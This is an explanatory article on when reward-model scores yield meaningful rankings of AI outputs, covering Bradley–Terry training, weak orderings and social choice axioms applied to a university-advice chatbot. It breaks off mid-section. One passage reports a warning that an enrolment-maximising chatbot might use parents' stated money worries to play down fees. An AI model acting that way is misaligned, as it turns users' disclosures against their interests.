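# When a Reward Model's Scores Give a Meaningful Ranking of AI Outcomes for a Stakeholder

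## Reward models, utility functions and weak orderings

A reward model is a trained function that takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns a real number, the answer's score. Developers of language models use the score as a stand-in for human judgment, so people are expected to prefer a high-scoring answer to a low-scoring one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write the function as r: X × Y → ℝ, where X is the set of prompts, Y the set of answers and ℝ the real numbers. Because any two real numbers can be compared, the scores always rank the answers to a prompt, possibly with ties. But the ranking may not match what a particular person prefers. Whether it does depends on how the scores were produced and what someone wants to conclude from them.

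An outcome is any output that the AI system could produce for a given input, such as an answer to a prompt. A stakeholder is a person or group whom the system affects and whose preferences over outcomes should count. Examples include a student who asks the system a question and patients whose hospital uses a language model to draft replies to them.

Reward models exist because no one can write down a full rule for what makes an answer good. Halpern and colleagues point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it. Developers therefore collect judgments on concrete answers and fit a function to them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this approach common. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; September 2026 edition) describes three stages. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions,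 then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

The reward model is normally a language model too. Developers usually start from the model that already follows instructions and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number.

### From choices to training data

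In the standard set-up, an annotator, often a paid contractor, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The choice is recorded as a pairwise comparison, which consists of the prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" one. "Chosen" means only that the annotator judged that answer better than the other, and both may be wrong.

Training adjusts the network until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. They then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

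Annotators often report more than the training uses. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic interface had eight points and therefore no middle, so annotators who saw no difference still had to pick a side. Developers usually reduce either scale to a chosen and a rejected answer and discard the strength of the preference. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a wider gap in scores where annotators had reported a stronger preference, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew. Developers also reduce rankings to pairs. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs for four answers and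 36 for nine.

Programs and language models produce a growing share of the labels. In mathematics, a program can check the result and mark the correct solution as chosen. For less clear-cut questions, developers use a language model as a judge. They give it instructions, the prompt and both answers, and it picks one answer or declares a tie. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one by a strong language model less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's labels are consistent but can be systematically biased. Several studies found, for instance, that language models prefer their own answers to those of other models. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows what mix of human and machine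 labels they use.

A judge can also be the better source for reasons that benchmarks don't capture. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for generating preference data, labelled its answers with Alibaba's language model Qwen 3 235B, although an available specialised reward model did better on the public test introduced in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In early experiments, language models trained on labels based on that reward model's scores were markedly worse. Developers therefore need more evidence about a reward model than its accuracy on a test set.

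### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. Rejection sampling starts the same way, commonly with 10 to 30 answers per prompt, but developers then train the language model further on the highest-scoring answers. They also use scores to filter training data.

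Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. A developer can select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, or the five highest-scoring answers in the whole table. In his example, the second method selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. The first method compares only answers to the same prompt, as the annotators did, while the second also compares answers to different prompts, which annotators in the standard set-up never did.

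In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers like the high-scoring ones, over many rounds. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, so the size of each score matters as well as its rank.

### Weak orderings

Economists and mathematicians define a ranking without any numbers. They start from the relation "at least as good as". Write A ≽ B for "outcome A is at least as good as outcome B, by this stakeholder's preferences". The relation is a weak ordering if it has two properties:

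- Completeness: for any two outcomes A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A weak ordering defines two other relations. Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. Indifference, A ~ B, holds when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A, meaning the two outcomes tie.

Take a prompt that Lambert uses, from someone who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. He sets a warm, supportive reply beside a blunt one. Add a third reply, the warm one with a bad spelling mistake in it. A stakeholder who likes the warm and the blunt reply equally well, and either of them better than the misspelt one, has the weak ordering

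warm ~ blunt ≻ misspelt.

A strict ranking allows no ties, so it must place the warm reply above or below the blunt one even if the stakeholder values them equally. Three answers have thirteen possible weak orderings, of which six are strict rankings and seven contain a tie.

A partial order need not be complete. Suppose a second stakeholder prefers the warm reply to its misspelt version but cannot compare the blunt reply with either, since comfort and a push to get on with the work seem to her different kinds of help. Her missing comparisons cannot be recorded as ties, because the blunt reply would then tie with both of the others, and transitivity would make the warm reply tie with the misspelt one, although she prefers the warm one. Her preferences therefore form a partial order but not a weak ordering. Scores cannot represent them, because the ordering of real numbers is complete and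 transitive, and any score for the blunt reply puts it above, below or level with each of the others.

Exact ties are a milder problem. A neural network rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so a reward model nearly always places one of two equally good answers slightly ahead. Malik and colleagues built a test for such cases from 102 prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if every right answer scores above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for indifference, though it relies on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

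### Utility functions, ordinal and cardinal

A utility function u assigns each outcome a real number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. A preferred outcome therefore gets a higher number, and tied outcomes get the same number. Every weak ordering has a utility function if its outcomes can be listed in a sequence, finite or infinite. Written answers can be listed this way because they are finite texts in a given alphabet. A stakeholder whose preferences over answers are complete and transitive therefore has a utility function for them, even if nobody has worked it out. At its best, a reward model estimates such a function, including for prompts and answers nobody has labelled.

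The utility function is never unique. For the first stakeholder above, scores of 3, 3 and 1 for the warm, the blunt and the misspelt reply represent the preferences, and so do 100, 100 and −5. Any utility function can be turned into any other for the same preferences by an order-preserving transformation, which is a strictly increasing change of the scores. Cubing, for example, turns scores of 2, 1 and −3 into 8, 1 and −27, which are in the same order. Squaring is not order-preserving when some scores are negative, since it turns the same scores into 4, 1 and 9 and puts the worst answer on top.

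Numbers give ordinal information when they carry only an order. Placings in a race, for example, show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. Cardinal information also includes how the differences compare in size, as on a temperature scale. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20. The same ratio holds in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 104 and the steps are 18 and 36 degrees. A cardinal scale leaves the zero point and the unit open, so it permits only changes that multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant, as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

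The distinction doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, because any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves the same answer on top. It does matter for reinforcement learning. Halpern and colleagues show that, ideally, this training makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the score and β controls how strongly training favors high scores. If two answers start out equally likely, β is 1, and their scores are 2 and 1, the first answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the second after training. Doubling both scores leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the first answer about 7.4 times as likely. Two reward models can therefore agree on every ranking and still produce language models that behave differently.

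### When a statement about scores is meaningful

In measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent the things people measure, a statement about scores is "meaningful" if it stays true under every change of scale consistent with the evidence. If today is 20 degrees Celsius and yesterday was 10, it is meaningful to say that today is warmer, but not that it is twice as warm, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

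The permissible changes of scale depend on what people measured. If we know only the order in which a stakeholder would rank some answers, any transformation that preserves that order is permissible. "Answer A is better than answer B" is then meaningful, but "A beats B by more than B beats C" is not, since stretching one part of the scale can reverse it. Most statements about averages are not meaningful either. For example, if one language model produces two answers with scores 0 and 9, and another produces two answers that both score 4, the first has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. Taking the square root of every score preserves their order but changes the averages to 1.5 and 2, which puts the second model ahead. Reinforcement learning maximises an average, so developers who use it need data that establish more than an order. Pairwise comparisons may provide this if the Bradley–Terry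 assumption holds, because the scores then have to match how often annotators choose one answer over another.

For reward scores to give a meaningful ranking for a stakeholder, the ranking has to hold up under every rescaling that the data leave open, and it has to reflect the stakeholder's own preferences. If a hospital's reward model learned from the judgments of contractors or a language model, it may rank answer A above answer B under every permitted rescaling even though the patients would not. The contractors may also disagree with each other. Halpern and colleagues stress that fitting one score to people who disagree merges their conflicting judgments into a single collective preference, usually without anyone having chosen the rule for merging them. Lambert adds that people's preferences drift over time and vary with how an interface displays the options, so even one person's choices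 may be an unreliable guide to what she prefers.

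## From scores to a ranking: a 2026 proposal to treat AI systems as voting rules

When developers fit one reward model to people who disagree, nobody can see how much weight each person received. An alternative is to keep a separate ranking of outputs for each stakeholder and check the AI system's answers against all of them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. It treats an AI system as a voting rule, with possible outputs as the candidates and stakeholders as the voters. A voting rule requires information about how each voter compares the candidates, but no stakeholder can compare everything an AI system might write, so reward models are used to supply the comparisons. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

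### The framework

An AI system f receives an input X, such as a question to a chatbot. Each of n stakeholders also tells the system what he or she wants from it. Bachmann and colleagues call these statements "stated preferences" and write them P₁ to Pₙ. The system then returns an output Y:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

A stated preference can take almost any form, such as a sentence of instructions or a set of labelled comparisons, and it may or may not depend on the input. The framework requires only that it provide a way to compare two possible outputs. Y₁ ≽ᵢ Y₂ means that, by stakeholder i's stated preferences, Y₁ answers the input X at least as well as Y₂ does. The comparison is always relative to an input, since a list of scholarships may be the better answer to one question and irrelevant to another.

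Once X is fixed, f picks one of its possible outputs, and the preferences of n people can influence the pick. Social choice theorists call this a social choice function when the options are candidates and the people are voters. The definition also covers bad rules, such as a dictatorship that always returns voter 1's favourite. Bachmann and colleagues remark that many current AI systems have no channel for the public's preferences, which one could see as a more extreme dictatorship.

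### Why stated preferences are not enough

A chatbot has far too many possible answers for a stakeholder to rank them all from first to last, as a voter can rank five candidates in an election. Even 100 answers to a single question make 4,950 pairs to compare.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe how preference data are less complete than the ballots voting theory usually assumes. Voting theory usually starts with a fixed, finite list of candidates and a complete ranking from every voter. In RLHF, the possible answers are unlimited, each annotator sees only a small number of them, and only a few annotators see any given answer. Developers still want a score for every possible answer, including those no annotator has seen.

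Written instructions leave different gaps. The instruction "Mention scholarships" separates answers that mention them from answers that don't, but it doesn't rank fifty answers that all mention them. It also doesn't determine whether an accurate answer without scholarships is better than a sloppy one with them.

Bachmann and colleagues therefore expect developers to infer the missing comparisons automatically. Developers can train a reward model for the stakeholder, which then scores any output, or they can use what the paper calls a constitutional approach, in which they write down principles and a language model applies them. Either way, a model infers most of the comparisons attributed to a stakeholder from the little she stated.

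Dai and Fleisig distinguish two tasks: generalising from known preferences to new outputs, and combining the preferences of different people. They find that research on RLHF has concentrated almost entirely on the first. Giving each stakeholder her own reward model separates these tasks, because each model generalises from one person's preferences and f combines the preferences of different stakeholders.

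### Why scores always give a weak ordering

According to Bachmann and colleagues, a reward model that assigns real numbers to outputs for stakeholder i fits their framework because it implies a weak ordering of those outputs. They don't prove this, but the proof is short.

For a fixed input, let u be a function that gives each possible output one real number. We write Y₁ ≽ Y₂ to mean u(Y₁) ≥ u(Y₂).

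- Completeness: take any two outputs Y₁ and Y₂. Of any two real numbers, the first is at least as large as the second or the second is at least as large as the first. So u(Y₁) ≥ u(Y₂) or u(Y₂) ≥ u(Y₁), which means that Y₁ ≽ Y₂ or Y₂ ≽ Y₁.
- Transitivity: suppose that Y₁ ≽ Y₂ and Y₂ ≽ Y₃. Then u(Y₁) ≥ u(Y₂) and u(Y₂) ≥ u(Y₃). The order of the real numbers is transitive, so u(Y₁) ≥ u(Y₃), and therefore Y₁ ≽ Y₃.

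The relation is complete and transitive, so it is a weak ordering. Two outputs tie exactly when their scores are equal.

The proof uses only the fact that u assigns one fixed real number to every output. It does not use training data, labels or any information about the stakeholder. Counting the letters in each answer would also produce a weak ordering, as would assigning each answer a random number and keeping it fixed. A developer who shows that a reward model yields a weak ordering for the parents of school pupils has therefore shown nothing about the parents. The ordering is theirs only if u is a utility function for their actual preferences, which the developer would need evidence to establish.

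The result distinguishes scores from direct comparisons. A language model that picks the better of two answers without scoring them may pick the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Its comparisons need to be checked for transitivity, while those based on a scoring function are always transitive. A ranking based on scores can therefore conceal intransitive or incomplete preferences.

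### The university-advice chatbot

Bachmann and colleagues illustrate the framework with a chatbot that helps secondary school students find a university programme. A student asks what to study if they like playing and thinking about video games. The example has ten stakeholders. Educational authorities want the chatbot to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements, and eight educational institutions each want their own agenda to feature prominently in the answer. The student is not one of the ten, so no ordering represents the person who will act on the advice. Bachmann and colleagues count anyone a system affects as a possible stakeholder and leave the choice of stakeholders to each application.

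The example contains no scores, so suppose reward models for the authorities, the parents and one of the universities score three answers. Answer A lists public and private programmes with their scholarships and entry requirements. Answer B lists the same programmes without those details. Answer C recommends the university's own degree in game design and little else.

| Stakeholder | A | B | C | Ordering |
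|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.5 | A ~ B ≻ C |
| Parents | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A ≻ B ~ C |
| University | −1 | −1 | 3 | C ≻ A ~ B |

Each row of scores gives a ranking. The authorities' reward model scores A and B equally, so they tie, and both rank above C. For the parents, A ranks first, and B and C tie because neither has the details they asked for. The university prefers C and is indifferent between A and B, which both treat it like any other institution.

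### Which answers the axioms rule out

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, properties that a good rule should have. Bachmann and colleagues first consider anonymity, the requirement that a rule treat all voters alike, and doubt that it suits AI systems. Some stakeholders have more at stake and may deserve more weight, and a system could satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone. Bachmann and colleagues then adapt four other axioms.

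In an election, unanimity means that a candidate whom every voter ranks first should win. Stated preferences are rarely detailed enough to identify anyone's favourite among all possible outputs, so Bachmann and colleagues restate the axiom for pairs. If every stakeholder strictly prefers Y₁ to Y₂, and the system could have returned Y₁, it should not return Y₂. In the chatbot example, the axiom rules out no outputs, because the authorities and the university are indifferent between A and B, and the university disagrees with the other two stakeholders about C.

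Pareto efficiency requires less agreement to exclude an output. The system should not return Y₂ if it could have returned an output Y₁ that every stakeholder finds at least as good and at least one strictly prefers. This excludes B, because returning A instead would benefit the parents and leave the authorities and the university no worse off. C is not excluded, because replacing it with A or B would make the university worse off.

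The survival of C shows that Pareto efficiency has little to do with fairness. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an output can be ideal for one stakeholder, terrible for all the others and still Pareto-efficient. They suggest looking for unfairness over many answers, for example by checking whether the chatbot keeps leaving out a university that offers suitable programmes. They also suggest that a group making up a given percentage of the stakeholders should influence at least that percentage of the decisions. Ideally, they add, such a procedure would give priority to those whom an answer affects most, but this would require more information than orderings provide.

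The majority criterion is another extension of unanimity. It excludes Y₂ if a strict majority of stakeholders prefer some available Y₁ to it. The authorities and the parents both prefer A to C, so the criterion excludes C. It allows B, since only the parents strictly prefer A to B and the other stakeholders are indifferent. So only A satisfies both Pareto efficiency and the majority criterion.

No output may be left in other cases. Suppose that three stakeholders rank three answers as follows:

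1. D ≻ E ≻ F
2. E ≻ F ≻ D
3. F ≻ D ≻ E

Two of the three stakeholders prefer D to E, two prefer E to F, and two prefer F to D. Each stakeholder has a coherent ordering, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so every answer loses to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox of voting to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. A system that has to return one of these answers therefore violates the pairwise majority criterion that Bachmann and colleagues use. The election version of the criterion avoids this because it applies only when a majority share the same favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same difficulty for a rule that selects whatever wins or ties every pairwise vote, since there may be no such option.

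Dai and Fleisig find no clear counterpart to the majority axiom in reward modelling, because a reward model scores every answer instead of choosing one. They do adapt unanimity. If every person in a population values one answer above another by more than some margin, the reward model's scores should also differ by more than that margin. This version has to hold for people and answers absent from the training data, which makes it much harder to verify than unanimity among a known set of voters.

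### Participation, and a reversed formula

Participation requires that stating a preference never leaves a stakeholder with a worse output than staying silent would. Some well-known voting rules violate it. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) credits Fishburn and Brams with showing that the single transferable vote does, and with naming this failure the no-show paradox.

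Suppose thirteen stakeholders rank three answers, D, E and F. The system repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next choice on each ranking. Three stakeholders rank D ≻ E ≻ F, four rank E ≻ F ≻ D, and six rank F ≻ D ≻ E. D has the fewest first places and drops out, its three votes pass to E, and E beats F by 7 to 6. Then two more stakeholders join, who both rank D ≻ E ≻ F. D now has five first places, E four and F six, so E drops out. Its votes pass to F, which beats D by 10 to 5, so by joining, the two newcomers have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

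AI systems could violate participation more directly. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a system may use what people tell it to pursue its main objective, even against their interests. For instance, if the parents tell a chatbot built to maximise enrolments that money worries them, it might play down the fees.

The definition should read, for every stakeholder i:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≽ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ).

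The output with i's preferences is on the left and the output without them is on the right. The preprint by Bachmann and colleagues reverses the two sides, although the surrounding text describes the axiom correctly. As printed there, the formula requires that nobody ever gain from taking part, so a system that punished every stakeholder who spoke up would satisfy it. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) uses the usual direction, in which a voter weakly prefers the outcome when present to the outcome when absent. A test based on the reversed formula would favor the wrong systems.

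A system that always gives the same answer also satisfies participation, since no one's input can change the output and leave them worse off. Bachmann and colleagues raise this objection to anonymity, yet they call participation a first step towards real influence for stakeholders. But participation only protects people from being harmed by their own input and does not give them any influence.

Participation can also conflict with the majority criterion, which requires the system to return any output that beats each of the others in a majority vote. Hervé Moulin proved that no voting rule can satisfy both axioms once there are at least 4 alternatives and 25 voters, as *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* recounts. A chatbot with thousands of possible answers and a few dozen stakeholders exceeds both numbers. Its developers would have to decide which axiom they are willing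 to see violated, and how often.

### Measuring violations

Nobody can prove that a large language model satisfies an axiom for every possible input, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations. To test participation, a tester collects inputs together with stakeholders' stated preferences, runs the system on each input with all the preferences, then runs it again leaving out each stakeholder's in turn. The measure is the share of these comparisons in which the stakeholder does at least as well by taking part. With 100 questions and ten stakeholders, this takes 1,100 runs and gives 1,000 comparisons.

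Randomness makes the participation rate harder to interpret. Most AI systems give varying answers to the same question, so a system that ignores its stakeholders will still produce different outputs with and without a given preference. If the scores never tie, the output produced with the preference will score higher about half the time, for an expected participation rate of 50 per cent. A system that ignores everyone but always gives the same answer to the same question would reach 100 per cent. Repeated runs, and a comparison with a system known to ignore stakeholders, would help to tell these cases apart.

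The other three axioms concern every pair of possible outputs, which is far too many to check. Bachmann and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first is to sample alternatives to the output the system returned and count how often one reveals a violation. This depends on sampling the right alternatives, which can be hard even when good ones are common, so stakeholders might propose some themselves. The second, which Bachmann and colleagues consider more practical, is to compare the system's output with the one it gives when it receives no stakeholder preferences. If the output without preferences is better according to the axiom, collecting preferences has made the output worse by that axiom's standard.

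The second shortcut takes little work but misses many breaches of Pareto efficiency. Suppose the chatbot returns B when it has the stakeholders' preferences and C when it doesn't. The authorities prefer B to C, so the comparison reveals no breach, even though A was available and the chatbot should not have returned B.

Both shortcuts also depend on the reward models that supply the comparisons. In the chatbot example, Pareto efficiency excludes B only because the authorities' scores for A and B are exactly equal. If their score for B rose from 1.2 to 1.21, the authorities would prefer B, and the axiom would no longer exclude it. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, and without them "at least as good" means the same as "strictly better", so Pareto efficiency excludes the same outputs as unanimity. A tester who wants to distinguish the two has to decide how small a score difference counts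 as a tie.

Poor reward models can even make a system look good. If ten stakeholders' scores were random and independent, the chance that a given alternative beat the system's output for all ten would be 1 in 1,024. A tester would find hardly any violations of unanimity, whatever the system did. A low count of violations is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the scores track what the stakeholders want. Bachmann and colleagues add that any such measure depends heavily on the test data, and leave building benchmarks to future work.

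### Arrow's theorem

The four axioms apply to a system that picks one output. Developers might want more than that, namely a single ranking of all outputs for the stakeholders as a group, which they could use to train the system. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method can derive such a ranking from individual orderings if it has to meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them in roughly these terms:

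- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every combination of individual weak orderings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a weak ordering.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two.

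No method satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Even with only three answers and three stakeholders, the first condition requires the method to handle all 13³, or 2,197, combinations of weak orderings. Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except social ordering, because it can produce cycles like the one above.

A single reward model for the whole group always meets the social ordering condition, because scores always give a weak ordering. If the model depends only on the stakeholders' orderings and must work for every combination of them, it therefore violates at least one of weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and independence. The scores alone don't show which condition it violates.

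Most familiar voting methods violate independence. In the Borda count, each voter gives 4 points to the first of four alternatives, 3 to the second, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with fifteen voters in which alternative z beats alternative x by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes her ranking from y ≻ x ≻ z ≻ w to x ≻ y ≻ w ≻ z. She still prefers x to z, and no other voter's ranking has changed, yet x now wins by 52 to 51. For a chatbot, the group's ranking of two answers would depend on what people think of other answers, including some the chatbot would never give.

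Developers can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping the first condition. Majority voting produces no cycles if the alternatives can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it on either side. Preferences about how cautious a medical chatbot should be might have this form, but preferences about what a student should read at university probably don't.

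The third way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than orderings contain. Arrow ruled this out because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Reward scores have sizes as well as an order, but adding them across stakeholders requires a common unit, which separately trained reward models don't provide. The university's score of 3 for answer C is larger than the authorities' 1.2 for A, but the two can't be meaningfully compared, since multiplying all of the university's scores by ten would leave its ordering unchanged.

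Arrow's theorem is about group rankings, so it doesn't directly limit a system that only picks one answer, but a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite does. If a rule always picks exactly one winner, accepts every combination of orderings, can pick at least three different winners and has no dictator, then some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences. The eight institutions in the chatbot example would have an obvious motive to try. Dai and Fleisig consider manipulation less pressing in reward modelling because there are very many alternatives and the result is a scoring function instead of a winner. Their reasoning offers less reassurance about Bachmann and colleagues' framework, in which the system returns a single answer and stakeholders address it directly.

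### What the framework assumes

Bachmann and colleagues set out the assumptions behind their model:

- The company that builds or controls the system is not a stakeholder, since it decides what f is.
- The number of possible inputs and outputs is very large.
- The system may return many different outputs to one input by chance, even if it ignores its stakeholders.
- The system's task puts hard limits on its outputs, so a stakeholder's favourite may be unavailable even when nobody else objects to it.
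- Developers may build stakeholders' preferences into the system by any technical means.
- Stakeholders' preferences concern only the outputs that the system returns.

Under the last assumption, a ranking leaves out preferences about how developers built the system, such as whose data they used or how much energy the training took. Bachmann and colleagues discuss those decisions separately in their paper. The ranking also leaves out what happens after the system answers. The parents in the example rank A above B because A mentions scholarships, but they presumably care about whether their children end up on a suitable course they can afford. If the scholarships in A are nearly impossible to win, the parents may come to regret their ranking, but the reward model will still give A the highest score.

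A well-informed stakeholder could consider the likely effects of two answers when comparing them, so her ordering of outputs would reflect their consequences as far as she can predict them. But some effects come from many answers together. If the chatbot recommends the same three degrees to every student who likes video games, those courses may fill up and most applicants will be turned away, even though each answer may have been the best available when a stakeholder compared the alternatives for one student.

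## What pairwise comparisons fix in a standard reward model

The parents in the chatbot example would need their own reward model, fitted to their choices between pairs of answers. Many sets of scores fit the same choices equally well, so the ranking is meaningful only where all of those sets rank the answers the same way.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and loss

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

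P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The first outcome's score minus the second's is the log-odds that the first is chosen. Equal scores give each outcome a 50 per cent chance. A difference of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, gives the higher-scoring outcome a 75 per cent chance, or odds of three to one, and a difference of 2.20 gives it 90 per cent, or nine to one.

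*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to get this formula. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives an answer's value plus a personal bias for that answer, and picks the answer that looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution instead gives the model that psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which has a slightly different curve.

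Training looks for scores that make the loss small. For one comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and the developer averages it over all comparisons. Suppose 100 parents compare A with B and 75 of them choose A. If A and B have equal scores, the average loss is 0.693. A lead of 2.20 for A lowers it to 0.655, and a lead of 1.10 gives the minimum, 0.562. The best-fitting scores therefore reproduce the share of parents who chose A.

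Doubling every score would change a predicted 75 per cent majority to 90 per cent, so the formula fixes the unit of the scores as well as their order. But the unit depends on the assumed curve. The score gap that predicts a 99 per cent majority is 4.2 times the gap that predicts a 75 per cent majority under the logistic curve, and 3.4 times under Thurstone's. Both curves put the answers in the same order.

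### One unknown constant for each prompt

The loss contains only differences between answers to the same prompt. Take two prompts with two answers each:

| Prompt | Answer | Score | Score after adding 10 to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should I study if I like video games? | A | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| | B | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| How do I apply for a scholarship? | C | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | D | 0.8 | 0.8 |

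In both columns, A scores 1.1 higher than B and C scores 2.2 higher than D, so the two columns give the same predicted probabilities and the same loss. But C scores highest of the four in the first column and below both A and B in the second. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show which column is right.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, write this freedom as a term c(x), which can take any value for each prompt x. Developers often shift all the scores so that their average is zero, but this fixes only one constant, so with 1,000 prompts, 999 constants are still free.

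Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect some uses of the scores. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to one prompt, so the constant cannot change the winner. In reinforcement learning, adding the constant multiplies exp(βr) by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels out of the new probabilities.

Other uses depend on the constants added to each prompt's scores. If a developer picks the five highest-scoring answers from Lambert's table of five prompts, adding 10 to one prompt's row puts all four of that prompt's answers among the five. A rule that blocks every answer scoring below zero would also block different answers after such a shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly points out that a single score does not give the probability that an answer is correct, and that developers who want to use scores for safety checks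 therefore need a separate calibration step.

Comparisons on 1,000 prompts can therefore support 1,000 orderings, one for each prompt. They don't support a single ordering of all the answers.

### Chains of comparisons

Even ranking the answers to one prompt requires enough comparisons to link them all. The comparisons form a graph in which each answer is a point and a line joins any two answers that someone has compared. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice probabilities determine all the scores, up to one shared constant, only if this graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons leads from any answer to any other.

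Four answers make six pairs, but comparing A with B, B with C, and C with D is enough to place all four on one scale. If 75 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the two score differences add up to 2.20, and the model predicts that 90 per cent prefer A to C, although nobody has compared those two. This prediction can be wrong, and if most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences.

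Suppose annotators compare only A with B and C with D. The graph then has two disconnected parts, each with its own constant, so C and D could both rank above A and B, both below them, or in between. Each prompt has its own constant for the same reason, because standard data contain no comparisons between answers to different prompts.

The way a company collects data can split the answers to one prompt into groups that are never compared with each other. If Spanish speakers compare only Spanish answers and English speakers only English ones, we can't tell from their choices whether the best Spanish answer is better than the worst English one. The same problem can arise between domains. A reward model trained only on comparisons within mathematics and within medicine will score answers in both, but a score of 4 for a medical answer and 2 for a mathematical one doesn't establish that the medical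 answer is better.

With a limited number of choices, a connected graph does not guarantee finite best-fitting scores. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that such scores exist only if, however one divides the answers into two groups, some answer in each group has beaten some answer in the other. A single comparison in which A beat B fails this test because B has never beaten A. A lead of 1.10 for A gives a loss of 0.288, a lead of 5 gives 0.007, and every larger lead lowers the loss further. Developers can keep the scores finite by penalizing large ones, but then the penalty determines how far A leads B.

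Standard preference data usually have too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each answer. Estimating scores for N answers would take on the order of N log N random comparisons, but Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset has only half as many comparisons as answers, because each answer appears in one comparison. For example, a dataset with 1,000 prompts and two answers to each has one comparison per prompt, which records one person's choice and doesn't link either answer to any other. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between language models, has far denser data. In the version Sun and colleagues cite, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model.

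### What a neural network adds

Reward models work on such data because they learn one function for scoring every prompt and answer, instead of estimating a separate score for each answer. The network turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from it. Comparisons involving one answer can therefore affect the score of another answer it was never compared with, if their embeddings have something in common.

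A simple version shows what this can and can't achieve. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of three features:

r = a × (mentions scholarships) + b × (is accurate) + v × (the question is about medicine).

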